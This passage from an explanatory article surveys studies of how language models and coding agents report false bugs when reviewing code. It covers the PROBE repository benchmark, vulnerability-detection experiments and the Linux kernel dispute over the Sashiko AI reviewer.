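| Correct solutions and copies with one inserted bug | Pick the correct one of four candidates | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Correct solutions and copies with one inserted bug | Tell other solutions from their buggy copies | 83.3% | 71.6% |

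On BigCodeBench, the direction derived from inserted bugs worked well for detecting other inserted bugs but did no better than guessing among independent programs. Part of the failure came from reading the activations at the wrong layer. Using programs from the benchmark itself to choose the layer raised accuracy to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%.

The small detectors had a similar problem, because some of what they learned from inserted bugs did not carry over to real ones. The result also casts doubt on how well Qwen's "buggy" direction would generalize, because Wang-Lin and colleagues measured its near-perfect separation on programs from one collection. Even if a direction ranks four candidates well, that does not set the score at which a reviewer should report a bug in a single program.

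### Whether unfamiliar code looks buggy

Single edits do more damage, Wang-Lin and colleagues guess, because a task has many correct solutions but a model may treat only one as correct. The model could write that version when rewriting the whole file, but when allowed to change only one place, it would have to work on somebody else's solution and would mistake the differences from its own version for bugs.

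A correct but less common way to count the boxes for red pens shows how this could break a program:

```python
red_boxes = red // per_box      # full boxes only
if red % per_box:               # any pens left over?
    red_boxes += 1
```

Suppose a line rounds down where the model predicts `math.ceil(red / per_box)`, so the model replaces that line and leaves the other two. For 25 pens in boxes of ten, the new line gives 3, but the check for leftover pens still adds one, so the result is 4 instead of 3. A whole-file rewrite would probably have dropped the check.

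The guess fits the lower damage rates of whole-file edits, but the researchers did not test it. The instructions for single edits could also explain part of the difference. They ask the model to name the most important bug and describe at length how to write the edit. Prompts that ask for a fix led other models to reject more correct code.

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) seem to offer direct evidence in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. They had eight models judge Java and Python functions written by people or by the same models. For each judge, they subtracted the share of functions that passed the tests from the share that the judge accepted, so a positive score means the judge was too generous and a negative score means it was too strict. For Java, the judges' scores averaged −0.37 on human-written code and between +0.32 and +0.42 on model-written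 code, depending on which model wrote it. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model.

Most of this gap comes from how the score works. The researchers had removed every task whose human-written solution failed its tests, so the only mistake a judge could make on the human code was to reject a correct solution. The models' code contained many failures that a judge could wrongly accept. A judge that ignores authorship, rejects 30% of correct functions and accepts half of the buggy ones would score −0.30 on a set with no buggy functions and +0.18 on a set in which 60% are buggy.

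A fairer comparison uses only functions that pass their tests. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions and 28% of all correct Java functions, including the human-written ones. Its false-alarm rate on correct model-written code was therefore below 28%. This supports the familiarity explanation, but the human-written and model-written functions also differ in difficulty, because the human solutions cover every task while the models' correct solutions cover only the tasks that a model solved.

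To avoid this problem in another experiment, the researchers took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted and rewrote each one without changing what it does. For example, they turned a `for` loop into a `while` loop, swapped the two branches of a condition, renamed a variable or added a useless statement. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half.

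Changes in the code's appearance probably caused many of these false alarms, since its behaviour stayed the same. Others may be noise, because both models had accepted each function once, and a model whose answers vary would reject some functions on a second try even without a rewrite.

Crupi and colleagues also read a sample of each judge's false alarms. In 33% of them, the judge cited statements that were not in the function or reported features as missing when they were present. In another 19%, it misunderstood a statement. The judges rarely objected to a function's appearance, though the functions they rejected may still have looked unusual.

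### Renamed variables and dead code

Models can also miss real bugs when the code is unfamiliar. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues inserted faults into Java and Python programs and asked ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, to name the faulty line. Whenever a model succeeded, they changed the program in ways that do not affect its behaviour and asked again. In 78% of these second attempts, the model no longer found the fault.

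Dead code, which never runs, made it harder for the models to find faults than misleading variable names or comments did. The models found the fault again in only about 20% of the programs with dead code, compared with 29% of those with misleading names and 26% of those with misleading comments. In a program that simulates a car, the fault was a wrong offset in the vertical movement. After the researchers added dead code for debugging a sensor, the model missed the fault and wrongly blamed a line in the dead code.

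The 78% figure has the same weakness as the rejected rewrites because the researchers retested only successes. A model that found a fault partly by luck would often miss it on a second try, even if the program were unchanged.

Newer models are much harder to distract. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) inserted 610 single-line faults, 132 of them wrong variables, into solutions to short programming exercises. They then rewrote the programs in five ways, from renaming variables to restructuring loops. Three models, Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8, had to find each fault by reading the code and the task description, without running anything.

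| Model | Faults found after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 97.9% |
| Luna 6 | 96.7% |

The models found between 98.2% and 99.9% of the faults in the original programs, and renaming and dead code made almost no difference. These results may differ from those of Haroon and colleagues partly because the programs were short, with a median of about 13 lines before rewriting, and came with precise descriptions. The programs Haroon and colleagues used averaged about 250 lines.

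The models were still somewhat sensitive to odd-looking code. Restructured loops and conditions wrapped in double negatives, such as `not (not x)`, lowered accuracy by up to 3.8 percentage points in a single recipe. In most of the new errors there, the models blamed a doubly negated condition that was correct. When encouraged to run the code, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 avoided about 60% of their remaining errors on the rewritten programs but used at least 14 times as much text.

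The models were told in the prompt that each program contained exactly one bug, so a model that identified a double negative as the bug was choosing the line that seemed most likely to be wrong. The experiment does not show whether it would have flagged the same condition in a correct program.

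## Functions judged without the rule they are meant to follow

Daxerer and colleagues gave their models a precise description of each short program. A function from a large project rarely comes with such a description, and whether it is correct can depend on code elsewhere or on a convention that nobody wrote down. A model that sees only the function has to guess what it is supposed to do, and wrong guesses may cause many of the model's false alarms.

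### Two calls that look alike

These two lines of C are simplified from real programs. Each requests memory and stores the returned address. The code that follows uses that address without checking it.

```c
queue = create_singlethread_workqueue("events");  /* a Linux driver */
text  = erealloc(text, length + 1);               /* another program */
```

The first line is a bug because `create_singlethread_workqueue` returns NULL, an empty address, when memory runs out, and a driver that tries to use it can crash. The second line is correct because the program defines its own `erealloc`, which ends the program if it can't get the memory and so never returns NULL. Neither line shows how its function handles this failure.

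*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second case, in which a program's developers had fixed a length counter that could overflow. Given only the fixed function, GPT-4o still called it vulnerable to attack because `erealloc` might return NULL. The researchers consider this reasonable, since even a human expert could not have judged the function reliably without seeing `erealloc`.

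### Six "bugs" in a correct function

*Decoding Logic Errors* (MacNeil, Leinonen and colleagues, 2023) is an early demonstration of the problem. It tested 964 programming students and OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 on three short C functions. Each function had a correct version and three versions with one inserted bug each. The models had to list all the errors, "if any", without being told what the function should do.

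GPT-4 found the inserted bug in 99.2% of its answers about buggy code, while the students found it in 34.5% of theirs. GPT-4 also reported errors in 71 of its 90 answers (79%) about the correct versions, although the paper's text implies a lower rate. The students recognised 92.8% of the correct code, partly because the researchers counted a blank answer as "no bugs".

In one answer, GPT-4 listed six "bugs" in a correct function called `CountZeros`.

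| Reported "bug" | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| No function prototype | The rest of the file |
| No `include` lines | The rest of the file |
| Inconsistent capital letters in the name | Nothing, as this is a matter of style |
| No handling of NULL or a negative length | What the callers pass in |
| No comments | Nothing, as this is a matter of style |
| Possible overflow if the length is very large | What the callers pass in |

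A prototype is a one-line declaration of a function's name and types. It is normally at the top of the file or in a separate header file, outside the snippet given to GPT-4. Four of the six complaints are therefore about code missing from the snippet. The other two are nitpicks that more code would not have prevented.

GPT-3 reported errors in far fewer of the correct functions than GPT-4 did. MacNeil and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had received more training in following instructions, which made its responses more accommodating to the user and led it to comment on minor issues too.

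### Scoring a model on pairs

A larger experiment, *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), measured what happens when a model does receive the missing rule. It studied mistakes that developers repeat across a large program. For example, the Linux kernel calls `create_singlethread_workqueue` in about 200 places, and its history contains 16 separate fixes for a missing check.

Wu and colleagues collected 850 kernel fixes and sorted them into 80 recurring patterns. They set aside one fix per pattern as an example and tested the models on the other 770. Each of these provides a pair of functions, one from before the fix and one from after it.

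Their main measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model flags the buggy version and clears the fixed one. Tossing a coin for each version gives 25% on average. A guesser that flags a share *p* of all functions at random scores *p* × (1 − *p*), so guessing "buggy" more than half the time lowers the score. Flagging 80% of functions this way catches 80% of the bugs but scores only 16%.

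The researchers compared six prompts:

1. The code alone, with the question whether it contains any bugs, such as a memory leak.
2. The code and the example fix for the same pattern.
3. The code and a rule written by a human expert.
4. The code and a rule that a language model had extracted from the example fix.
5. The same as the fourth, without the instruction to analyse the code line by line.
6. The code, the extracted rule and the example fix.

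For the call above, the extracted rule is that `create_singlethread_workqueue` may fail and return NULL, and its callers must check for NULL. The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent.

| Model | Code alone | Example fix | Human rule | Extracted rule | Extracted rule, no line-by-line analysis | Rule and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.0 | 50.9 | 67.7 | 70.1 | 23.7 | 57.5 |
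| Llama 3.3 8B | 16.8 | 39.0 | 57.9 | 52.5 | 14.4 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0 | 62.6 | 69.4 | 71.4 | 7.3 | 71.3 |
| Llama 4 | 17.3 | 63.9 | 72.8 | 79.1 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 29.1 | 71.9 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 74.6 | 80.9 |
| o4-mini | 37.3 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 84.1 |

Given only the code, four of the six models did worse than chance. Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini called most functions buggy, whether or not they were. The example fix raised every model's score by at least 22 points, and the extracted rule raised all of them further.

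Since the test set holds as many fixed functions as buggy ones, the false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Recall, code alone | False-alarm rate, code alone | Recall, extracted rule | False-alarm rate, extracted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78% | 66% | 85% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 31% | 31% | 65% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% | 50% | 78% | 8% |
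| Llama 4 | 83% | 72% | 86% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 82% | 59% | 89% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 85% | 54% | 93% | 10% |

Recall rose as false alarms fell, so the rule did more than make the models cautious. For the four larger models, the example fix alone had already cut the false-alarm rate to between 7% and 10%. With the rule, these models also found more bugs. Wu and colleagues think a raw fix contains too much unrelated detail. The fix also made the prompt more than twice as long.

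The smaller models needed the instruction to work through the code. Without it, Llama 3.3 70B answered "no" almost every time and found only 7% of the bugs. The results of the three strongest models changed much less, and o4-mini reasons internally before it answers even without the instruction.

### What else the rule tells the model

A rule supplies the missing fact, but it also names the function to examine and limits the question to one kind of mistake. Models given only the code had to look for any bug, and reporting a different, real defect in a fixed function counted as a false alarm. Limiting reports to one kind of mistake can remove many false alarms by itself, as with the filters that Chen and colleagues applied to GPT-4's answers.

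The code-alone prompt was also flawed because it ended with a question about whether the code violated "the coding rule" but included no rule. The fall in Llama 4's false-alarm rate from 72% to 7% is therefore an upper limit on the effect of missing information in this test. A prompt that named the suspect function and the type of mistake but left out the rule would have separated that effect from the effect of the flawed question.

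Wu and colleagues also matched every function with the rule that applied to it. A reviewer of unfamiliar code has to find that rule first. With *VulInstruct*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step for security bugs. Their system extracts expectations from past fixes, such as checking that a server's certificate belongs to the server the program meant to contact, and retrieves the ones that seem relevant to each new function.

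VulInstruct judged 17.2% of pairs correctly, compared with about 13% for the best alternative. The scoring also required a valid explanation, so these figures can't be compared with those of Wu and colleagues or with the 25% expected from guessing. Still, a gain of four points suggests that much of the benefit depends on having the right rule.

### Adding the surrounding code

Sometimes the missing information is elsewhere in the program. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 151 vulnerable functions from widely used datasets and found none that a reader could identify as vulnerable from the function alone. *Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a smaller share, 99 of 138 functions (72%), needed information from outside the function. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the functions, so the figure is an estimate. In 60% of the 99, the evidence was in the body of a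 called function, as with `erealloc`, and in 19% it was in checks made by a caller.

When Li, Zhang and colleagues gave newer models only the function, the results were similar to the code-alone scores above. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 27.3% of pairs correctly. GPT-5.5 judged 15.2% correctly, because it flagged about 94% of the vulnerable functions and most of the fixed ones.

Supplying the surrounding code has helped less than these figures would suggest:

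- *Mono* (2025) added relevant context to pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions. Paired detection improved by only 1.5% to 7.2%, and the best model reached 47%.
- Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, added the functions that the target calls. GPT-4.1 Mini's recall fell from 74% to 54%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 98%. They tested only vulnerable functions, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%.
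- Li, Xu and colleagues report a large gain. Without context, most of their 13 models had a precision of 0.50 to 0.55, about what guessing gives on pairs. With context, the largest came close to 0.8.

Some of the improvement in the last result must come from other changes that Li, Xu and colleagues made along with the context. They now counted a report about a fixed function as a false alarm only if it described the bug that the developers had fixed. If a model named some other problem, they told it to disregard that problem and look again. They also marked the relevant lines in the code.

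Tools that analyse whole projects also make errors of judgement. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) traced 14.6% of 5,896 false alarms to context lost between functions, and 63.3% to the tool misclassifying a particular point in the program. Coding agents face the same two difficulties, even though they can look up the missing code themselves.

Another way to deal with missing context is to have the model report the conditions under which code fails, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) describes a system that infers what the developer assumed and reports when that assumption fails. For the `erealloc` line, such a report would warn of a crash if `erealloc` can return NULL, which a programmer can check in seconds. The system correctly explained 39 of 50 recent vulnerabilities.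 It produced 7.9 findings for each one it explained, although some of the other findings may also have been real problems.

### Security functions and seven models in 2026

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, May 2026) tested seven of its eight models on isolated C, Java and Python functions. Each model judged 78 vulnerable functions and 72 safe ones. The last column is calculated and assumes that one function in 100 is vulnerable.

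| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision at one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 84.6% | 9.7% | 8% |
| Codex 5.3 | 82.1% | 15.3% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | 27.8% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4% | 33.3% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 36.1% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 43.1% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 45.8% | 2% |

A detection counted only if the model also named the exact type of vulnerability, so recall would be higher under a looser standard. GPT-5.4 ran without its reasoning mode, which may have lowered its score.

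Dahiya and colleagues work at SuperIntel, the company that built the top-ranked model. They conclude that cybersecurity needs specialised models, which SuperIntel develops, so they stand to gain if readers distrust general ones. The high false-alarm rates of the general models agree with other studies. The ranking at the top is less certain, because Defense-LLM raised seven false alarms and Codex 5.3 raised 11, a gap that could easily be due to chance. SuperIntel also trained its model partly on cases based on published vulnerabilities, and some of these may resemble the test functions.

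The researchers blame the general models' false alarms on security training data that over-represents vulnerable code. Four of the six general models found at least 95% of the vulnerable C functions, but at most 58% of their warnings about C were right. Missing context could produce a similar pattern, because the safety of a C function often depends on what its callers pass in. However, Defense-LLM saw the same isolated functions and raised few false alarms, perhaps because SuperIntel trained it to answer "safe" when in doubt. If that result holds up, training can remove many false alarms without added context.

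### What remains when the rule is supplied

Wu and colleagues then applied 135 rules to the whole Linux kernel. A simple program picked out 148,664 pieces of code to which a rule might apply, and Llama 4 flagged 22,568 of them. The researchers checked a random sample of 400 flagged pieces and confirmed 246 violations, a precision of 61.5%, compared with 92.2% in the paired test.

Precision fell on the full kernel because violations were rarer there, so the drop does not mean that Llama 4 performed worse. If the sample is typical and recall was again 86%, about 11% of the pieces broke a rule, and Llama 4 flagged between 6% and 7% of the pieces that did not, which is close to its 7% false-alarm rate in the paired test.

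Wu and colleagues found two main causes of the remaining false alarms in the paired test. The model misread the order in which code runs, for example by reporting that a function should release memory on a path that ends before it has requested any. It also confused functions with similar names, such as `clk_prepare` and `clk_prepare_enable`. Li, Xu and colleagues saw a comparable problem with DeepSeek-R1, which noticed the fix but wrongly judged it insufficient in 19 of 21 false alarms that a sister model had avoided.

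A rule can also be too general. One kernel function breaks a rule by not releasing memory after an error, but its callers release it. Some start-up functions omit error checks on purpose, because a failure that early is unlikely and the module would exit anyway. A reviewer would need the surrounding code as well as the rule to see that these functions are correct. More information can also cause errors. Models in Jin and Chen's study invented requirements that the task description did not contain.

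In the paired test, giving the three strongest models the rule removed 81% to 90% of their false alarms. The question was also narrower, so missing information alone accounts for less than that, though probably still for a large part when a model sees a single function. The remaining false alarms are mostly mistakes in reading the code, and they would still far outnumber the real bugs in a well-maintained project. If one call in 100 broke the rule, Llama 4 would raise about eight false alarms for every violation it found.

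## Coding agents searching whole repositories in 2026

A coding agent that searches a whole repository can look up the called functions and project conventions that a model misses when it sees only one function. But nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a real project to check an agent's reports against. For their benchmark PROBE, released in October 2026, Paina and colleagues built a partial list from the bugs that each project's maintainers later fixed.

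### How PROBE collects and matches bugs

The researchers took 20 open-source projects as they stood on 1 January 2025: ten in Python, six in TypeScript and four in JavaScript. Together they had about 1.1 million lines of code, not counting tests. The researchers then searched all changes up to 1 July 2026 for bugs that already existed at the start and that maintainers had since fixed, using language models for most of the sorting.

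| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| All changes to the 20 projects | 13,254 |
| Changes that fix a bug | 4,296 |
| Separate bugs in those changes | 4,763 |
| Bugs in code that already existed in January 2025 | 3,345 |
| Bugs that were already present in that code | 2,501 |
| Bugs left after merging duplicates | 2,457 |

The list of bugs contains some errors. The researchers checked a sample of 100 entries by hand and rejected 12. A coding agent that audited the whole list rejected 17 of the same 100. The two audits had only six rejections in common, so the researchers kept every entry. If about 12% of the entries are wrong, even an agent that found every real bug on the list would reach only 88% recall.

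To match an agent's reports to the list, a program first discards pairs with nothing in common in location, wording or code. For each remaining pair, Gemini 3.5 Flash judges whether fixing the cause of one problem would also fix the other. In `boxes_needed`, a report that the blue line divides `red` would match a maintainer's fix to that line. A report about `floor` would not, although both mistakes make the total wrong. In a test with 67 expert-confirmed matches, this method found 97.6% of them, and 98.8% of the matches it made were correct.

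PROBE measures recall and precision against this list, so reporting a real bug that no maintainer fixed in the 18 months lowers precision as much as reporting a bug that doesn't exist.

### One request or 740 sessions

The researchers first gave the agents one open-ended request to audit a whole repository. Claude Sonnet 5 reported 86 bugs across all 20 projects and GPT-5.6 Luna reported 65, or three to four per project. Each found less than 1% of the listed bugs.

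They then split the files into 740 small groups and started a separate session for each. Large files with many links to other files got their own sessions, and they grouped the rest by directory. The agent received the full text of its files, a description of the project and excerpts from the code that calls them or that they call. It could also open any other file.

The table shows how this changed the results for GPT-5.6 Luna.

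| Method | Reports | Recall | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request per project | 65 | 0.9% | 32.3% | $1 |
| 740 sessions with a short prompt | 1,826 | 5.8% | 8.3% | $18 |
| 740 sessions with the added context | 2,774 | 7.6% | 7.0% | $15 |

Splitting the work raised recall much more than adding context did. Precision fell, perhaps because an agent that reports only three bugs per project picks the most obvious ones.

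Nine models audited all 20 projects in this way. The best run found 20.8% of the listed bugs, and no run had a precision above 8.1%. Recall depended almost entirely on the number of reports a run made (correlation 0.94). This was also true when the researchers raised the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

| Model and effort | Reports | Recall | Precision | Cost |
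|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 3,903 | 11.4% | 7.5% | $276 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |

With more effort, the agents reported more bugs, and about the same share of them matched the list.

A tenth model, Claude Opus 5, audited only five projects because of its cost. Its recall was 21.2% and its precision was 10.0%, level with GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort on the same five. No whole-repository results of this kind seem to exist for newer OpenAI and Anthropic models, such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, which Farrag tested on short programs.

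Some of the fixes may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate recall. The researchers tested whether the agents found more of the bugs that maintainers had fixed early in the 18 months, and saw no clear difference. The test can't rule out inflated recall for three of the models, because their makers don't publish how recent their training data is.

### Real bugs outside the list

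A precision of 7% sounds as if 93% of the reports were false alarms, but most of the reports describe real bugs. One reason for the mismatch is that maintainers had not finished fixing the bugs from January 2025 when the 18 months ended. The researchers fitted curves to the pace of the fixes and estimated that maintainers would fix 5,195 to 5,884 of these bugs within five years, and 7,197 to 9,389 within ten. An agent that reported exactly those bugs would match only the 2,457 already on the list. Its precision would be

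- 2,457 / 5,195 ≈ 47% at the lowest estimate, and
- 2,457 / 9,389 ≈ 26% at the highest.

Even a perfect bug finder would therefore score between 26% and 47%. The curves fit the 18 months about equally well, but the eventual totals they project range from 13,030 bugs to almost 750,000, so the maximum score could be lower still.

The agents scored well below 26%, so the researchers also checked whether the reports that did not match the list were correct. They gave a panel of other agents 100 reports from each of the nine models. Each judge had access to the code and had to write a demonstration that triggers the bug with realistic input. If the first two judges disagreed, two more decided. The panel confirmed 96% of the reports that matched the list and 84% of those that did not.

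| Model | Reports | Precision | Share of sampled reports the panel confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4,204 | 6.9% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6,675 | 6.7% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5,019 | 8.1% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,093 | 7.6% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2,774 | 7.0% | 89% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 6,029 | 7.0% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3,867 | 6.4% | 73% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8,372 | 4.8% | 71% |
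| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,472 | 5.8% | 64% |

The last column leaves out the few reports on which the panel reached no verdict. The panel confirmed 89% to 95% of reports from one group of models and 64% to 73% from the other, a gap too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 have nearly the same precision, yet about one in 20 of Sol's reports was wrong, compared with more than one in three of Sonnet's.

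Since the judges were language models too, they could make the same mistakes as the agents, so one of the researchers graded 180 of the reports without seeing the panel's verdicts. The researcher and the panel both reached a verdict on 131 of these and agreed on 122 (93%). In the other nine, the panel had confirmed a report that the researcher rejected, so the panel confirmed 85% of the 131 reports and the researcher 79%. The researcher was unsure about another 43 reports, and the panel confirmed 35 of them, so the panel is probably a little generous.

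PROBE has no set of code known to be correct, so false-alarm rates can only be estimated roughly. If 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 6,675 reports were wrong, it raised about 340 false alarms in 1.1 million lines, or in about 0.6% of functions if each has 20 lines. For Claude Sonnet 5 the figure is about 2.2%. The researcher's stricter grading would raise these rates to roughly 1.5% and 2.5%. These are low compared with most false-alarm rates in studies that require the model to give a verdict on every piece of code.

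Maintainers may never fix many of the confirmed bugs. Paina and colleagues estimate that if the agents' reports keep matching fixes at the same rate, maintainers would fix only 21% to 27% of the reported bugs within ten years, and more than two-thirds of the valid ones would remain. Maintainers may not know about these bugs, may lack the time, or may not think them worth fixing.

Industry figures have the same ambiguity. Google Cloud says that fewer than 7% of findings from naive AI code scanning are true positives and that such scans often invent bugs. The figure concerns security and comes from a description of the company's own, more elaborate scanner. The remaining findings could be mostly invented bugs, or they could include real problems that nobody acted on, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how true positives were counted.

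### Hidden bugs in code that studies call correct

PROBE gives an idea of how much a measured false-alarm rate can rise when researchers assume that code without a reported bug is correct. If 95% of GPT-5.6 Sol's reports are right, it found about 6,300 real bugs, or one per 180 lines. If no two were in the same function, about one in nine 20-line functions would contain one. A reviewer that flagged exactly those functions would be right every time but would appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 11%.

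This is an upper estimate for ordinary project code because one function often contains several bugs and the panel was a little generous. Benchmark programs that have passed many tests should contain fewer hidden bugs, although Farrag found defects in many of them too.

The effect of hidden bugs in code labelled correct depends on what the detector is asked to find. The detectors that He and colleagues trained looked only for variable misuse, so they could not be marked wrong for reporting an unhandled empty list in a function labelled correct. Variable misuse is also much rarer than bugs of all kinds. Hidden bugs matter more when the prompt asks about any bug, as the code-alone prompt by Wu and colleagues did. Four of their six models flagged between 54% and 72% of the fixed kernel functions. At PROBE's rate, hidden bugs would account for about 11 of those percentage points. The rest would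 still be false alarms, as would most of GPT-4's reports on the functions that Chen and colleagues presumed correct.

### The bugs agents find and miss

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 to sort the bugs the agents reported and the bugs maintainers fix into 33 types, to see how the two groups differ. The table gives the types with the largest differences and those closest to variable and function misuse. The agents' figures are averages over 14 runs with different models and settings.

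| Type of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Unhandled edge value, such as zero or an empty list | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Wrong data source read | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Wrong argument in a call | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Name resolved to the wrong thing | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Incorrect public type declaration | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
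| Missing branch for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |

Agents mostly report mistakes that are visible in a line of code, such as a wrong sign or bound, while maintainers more often fix omissions. For example, if a program should read three date formats but handles only two, every line may be correct. A user who tries the third format notices the problem at once, but an agent can notice it only if it knows that the third format should work.

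No type corresponds exactly to variable or function misuse. The nearest to variable misuse is "wrong data source read", which covers code that takes a value from a plausible but incorrect place, as the blue line of `boxes_needed` does. A wrong variable passed to a function would count as a wrong argument. Calling the wrong function has no type of its own, and `floor` in place of `ceil` would probably count as wrong arithmetic. The three types in the table that concern wrong names or values make up 4.4% of the maintainers' fixes and a similar 6.0% of the agents' reports, but these shares don't show how many such bugs the agents miss.

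The bugs also differ in what it takes to reproduce them. About 84% of the bugs the agents report need only a particular input, compared with 74% of those the maintainers fix. Bugs that appear only on a certain platform or with a certain version of another package make up 10.8% of the fixes and 4.7% of the reports. Bugs that a person has to see, for example in a drawn chart, make up 3.8% of the fixes and 0.7% of the reports. Because the agents mainly read the code, Paina and colleagues suggest that using the software as its users do might uncover more of the bugs that maintainers fix.

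Agents and maintainers pick out different bugs even within one bug type. For a typical type, one run of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with another run 6.3 times as much as with the maintainers' list. Different models also tend to find the same bugs. Other models found a listed bug 5% of the time when all nine Luna runs had missed it and 87% of the time when all nine had found it. Searching with a second model would therefore mostly confirm what the first one found.

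### How often repeated runs agree

The same agent reports partly different bugs each time it runs. Recall and precision hardly changed across ten runs of GPT-5.6 Luna and five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 with the same settings. But on average, only 57% of the reports in one Luna run appeared in another, compared with 63% for Muse Spark.

A programmer can use the variation between runs to raise either recall or precision. Combining all reports from the five Muse Spark runs raised recall from 15.9% to 26.7%. Keeping only the reports that all ten Luna runs made raised precision from 7.0% to 10.5%. Bugs that an agent reports every time are therefore more likely to be ones that maintainers fix. Requiring more runs to agree generally raises precision and lowers recall. Precision here counts only matches with the list of fixed bugs, so the figures don't show how many false alarms the repetition removed.

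The researchers also modelled each possible report as having its own fixed probability of appearing in a run. In their model, a small core of reports appears in almost every run, while a very large number each have a low probability of appearing. This model fit the observed counts better than two models with a limited pool of reports. The ten Luna runs produced 7,472 distinct reports, 1,783 of which first appeared in the last five runs.

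In the fitted model, the number of distinct reports never stops growing. After *r* runs it grows roughly in proportion to *r* to the power 0.29, so doubling a large number of runs adds about 22% more reports. A repository, however, contains a limited number of real bugs, so eventually most new reports must be wrong:

share of false alarms among all distinct reports ≥ 1 − (real bugs / distinct reports).

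If a repository had 10,000 real bugs and the runs produced 20,000 distinct reports, at least half would be false alarms. Nobody knows the number of real bugs, so the formula can't produce a figure for PROBE, and ten runs are weak evidence of what happens after hundreds. But the formula shows why someone who reruns an agent to find more bugs should expect the later reports to be less reliable, and why reports that recur deserve attention first.

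### Linux developers and the reviewer Sashiko

In 2026, Linux kernel developers argued over how many false alarms to accept from Sashiko, an AI reviewer that reads patches (proposed code changes) and the code around them. Roman Gushchin develops Sashiko, and Google pays for its computing. According to the Sashiko website, it identified 53.6% of the bugs in a test on 1,000 recent kernel changes when using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test used changes that had passed human review and later needed a fix, according to Paf (2026) in *False positive identification rate*, a comment thread on a Linux news site. It therefore measured recall and not false alarms.

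The dispute began in March, in replies to Lorenzo Stoakes's (2026) patch series *mm/huge_memory: refactor zap_huge_pmd()*. Andrew Morton, who decides which changes to the kernel's memory-management code go forward, said he would not accept patches until all of Sashiko's comments were "resolved or convincingly refuted". Stoakes, who helps maintain that code, objected that about half of Sashiko's output was noise, that the maintainers were already overworked, and that Sashiko can produce unlimited comments while people have to check each one. Morton answered that the first rule is not to add bugs, and that a 50% hit rate easily justified the time. He considered slower development a good trade if it meant fewer bugs got in.

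Morton and Stoakes also disagreed about what the hit rate measured. According to *The role of LLMs in patch review* (2026), from the news site LWN, Morton counted reviews in which Sashiko was right at least once. Stoakes pointed out that a review usually contains several comments, so the rate for single comments must be worse. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), an analysis by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, gives Morton's rate as about 60% and counts 466 findings in 204 reviews, or 2.3 per review. If every review had 2.3 findings, a 60% rate for reviews would mean that between 26% and 60% of single findings were right. The share would be about a third if each finding were right or wrong independently of the others.

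OpenAI's formula for the value of a comment helps explain why both sides could be reasonable. At a hit rate of 50%, a comment is worth posting if half the harm of a missed bug outweighs the effort of checking plus half the harm of a false alarm. A kernel bug can affect a huge number of computers, which favours Morton. But the maintainers do the checking, and everybody who uses Linux benefits. Stoakes used the tool in some of his own reviews, but he wanted the maintainers of each part of the code to decide how to use it.

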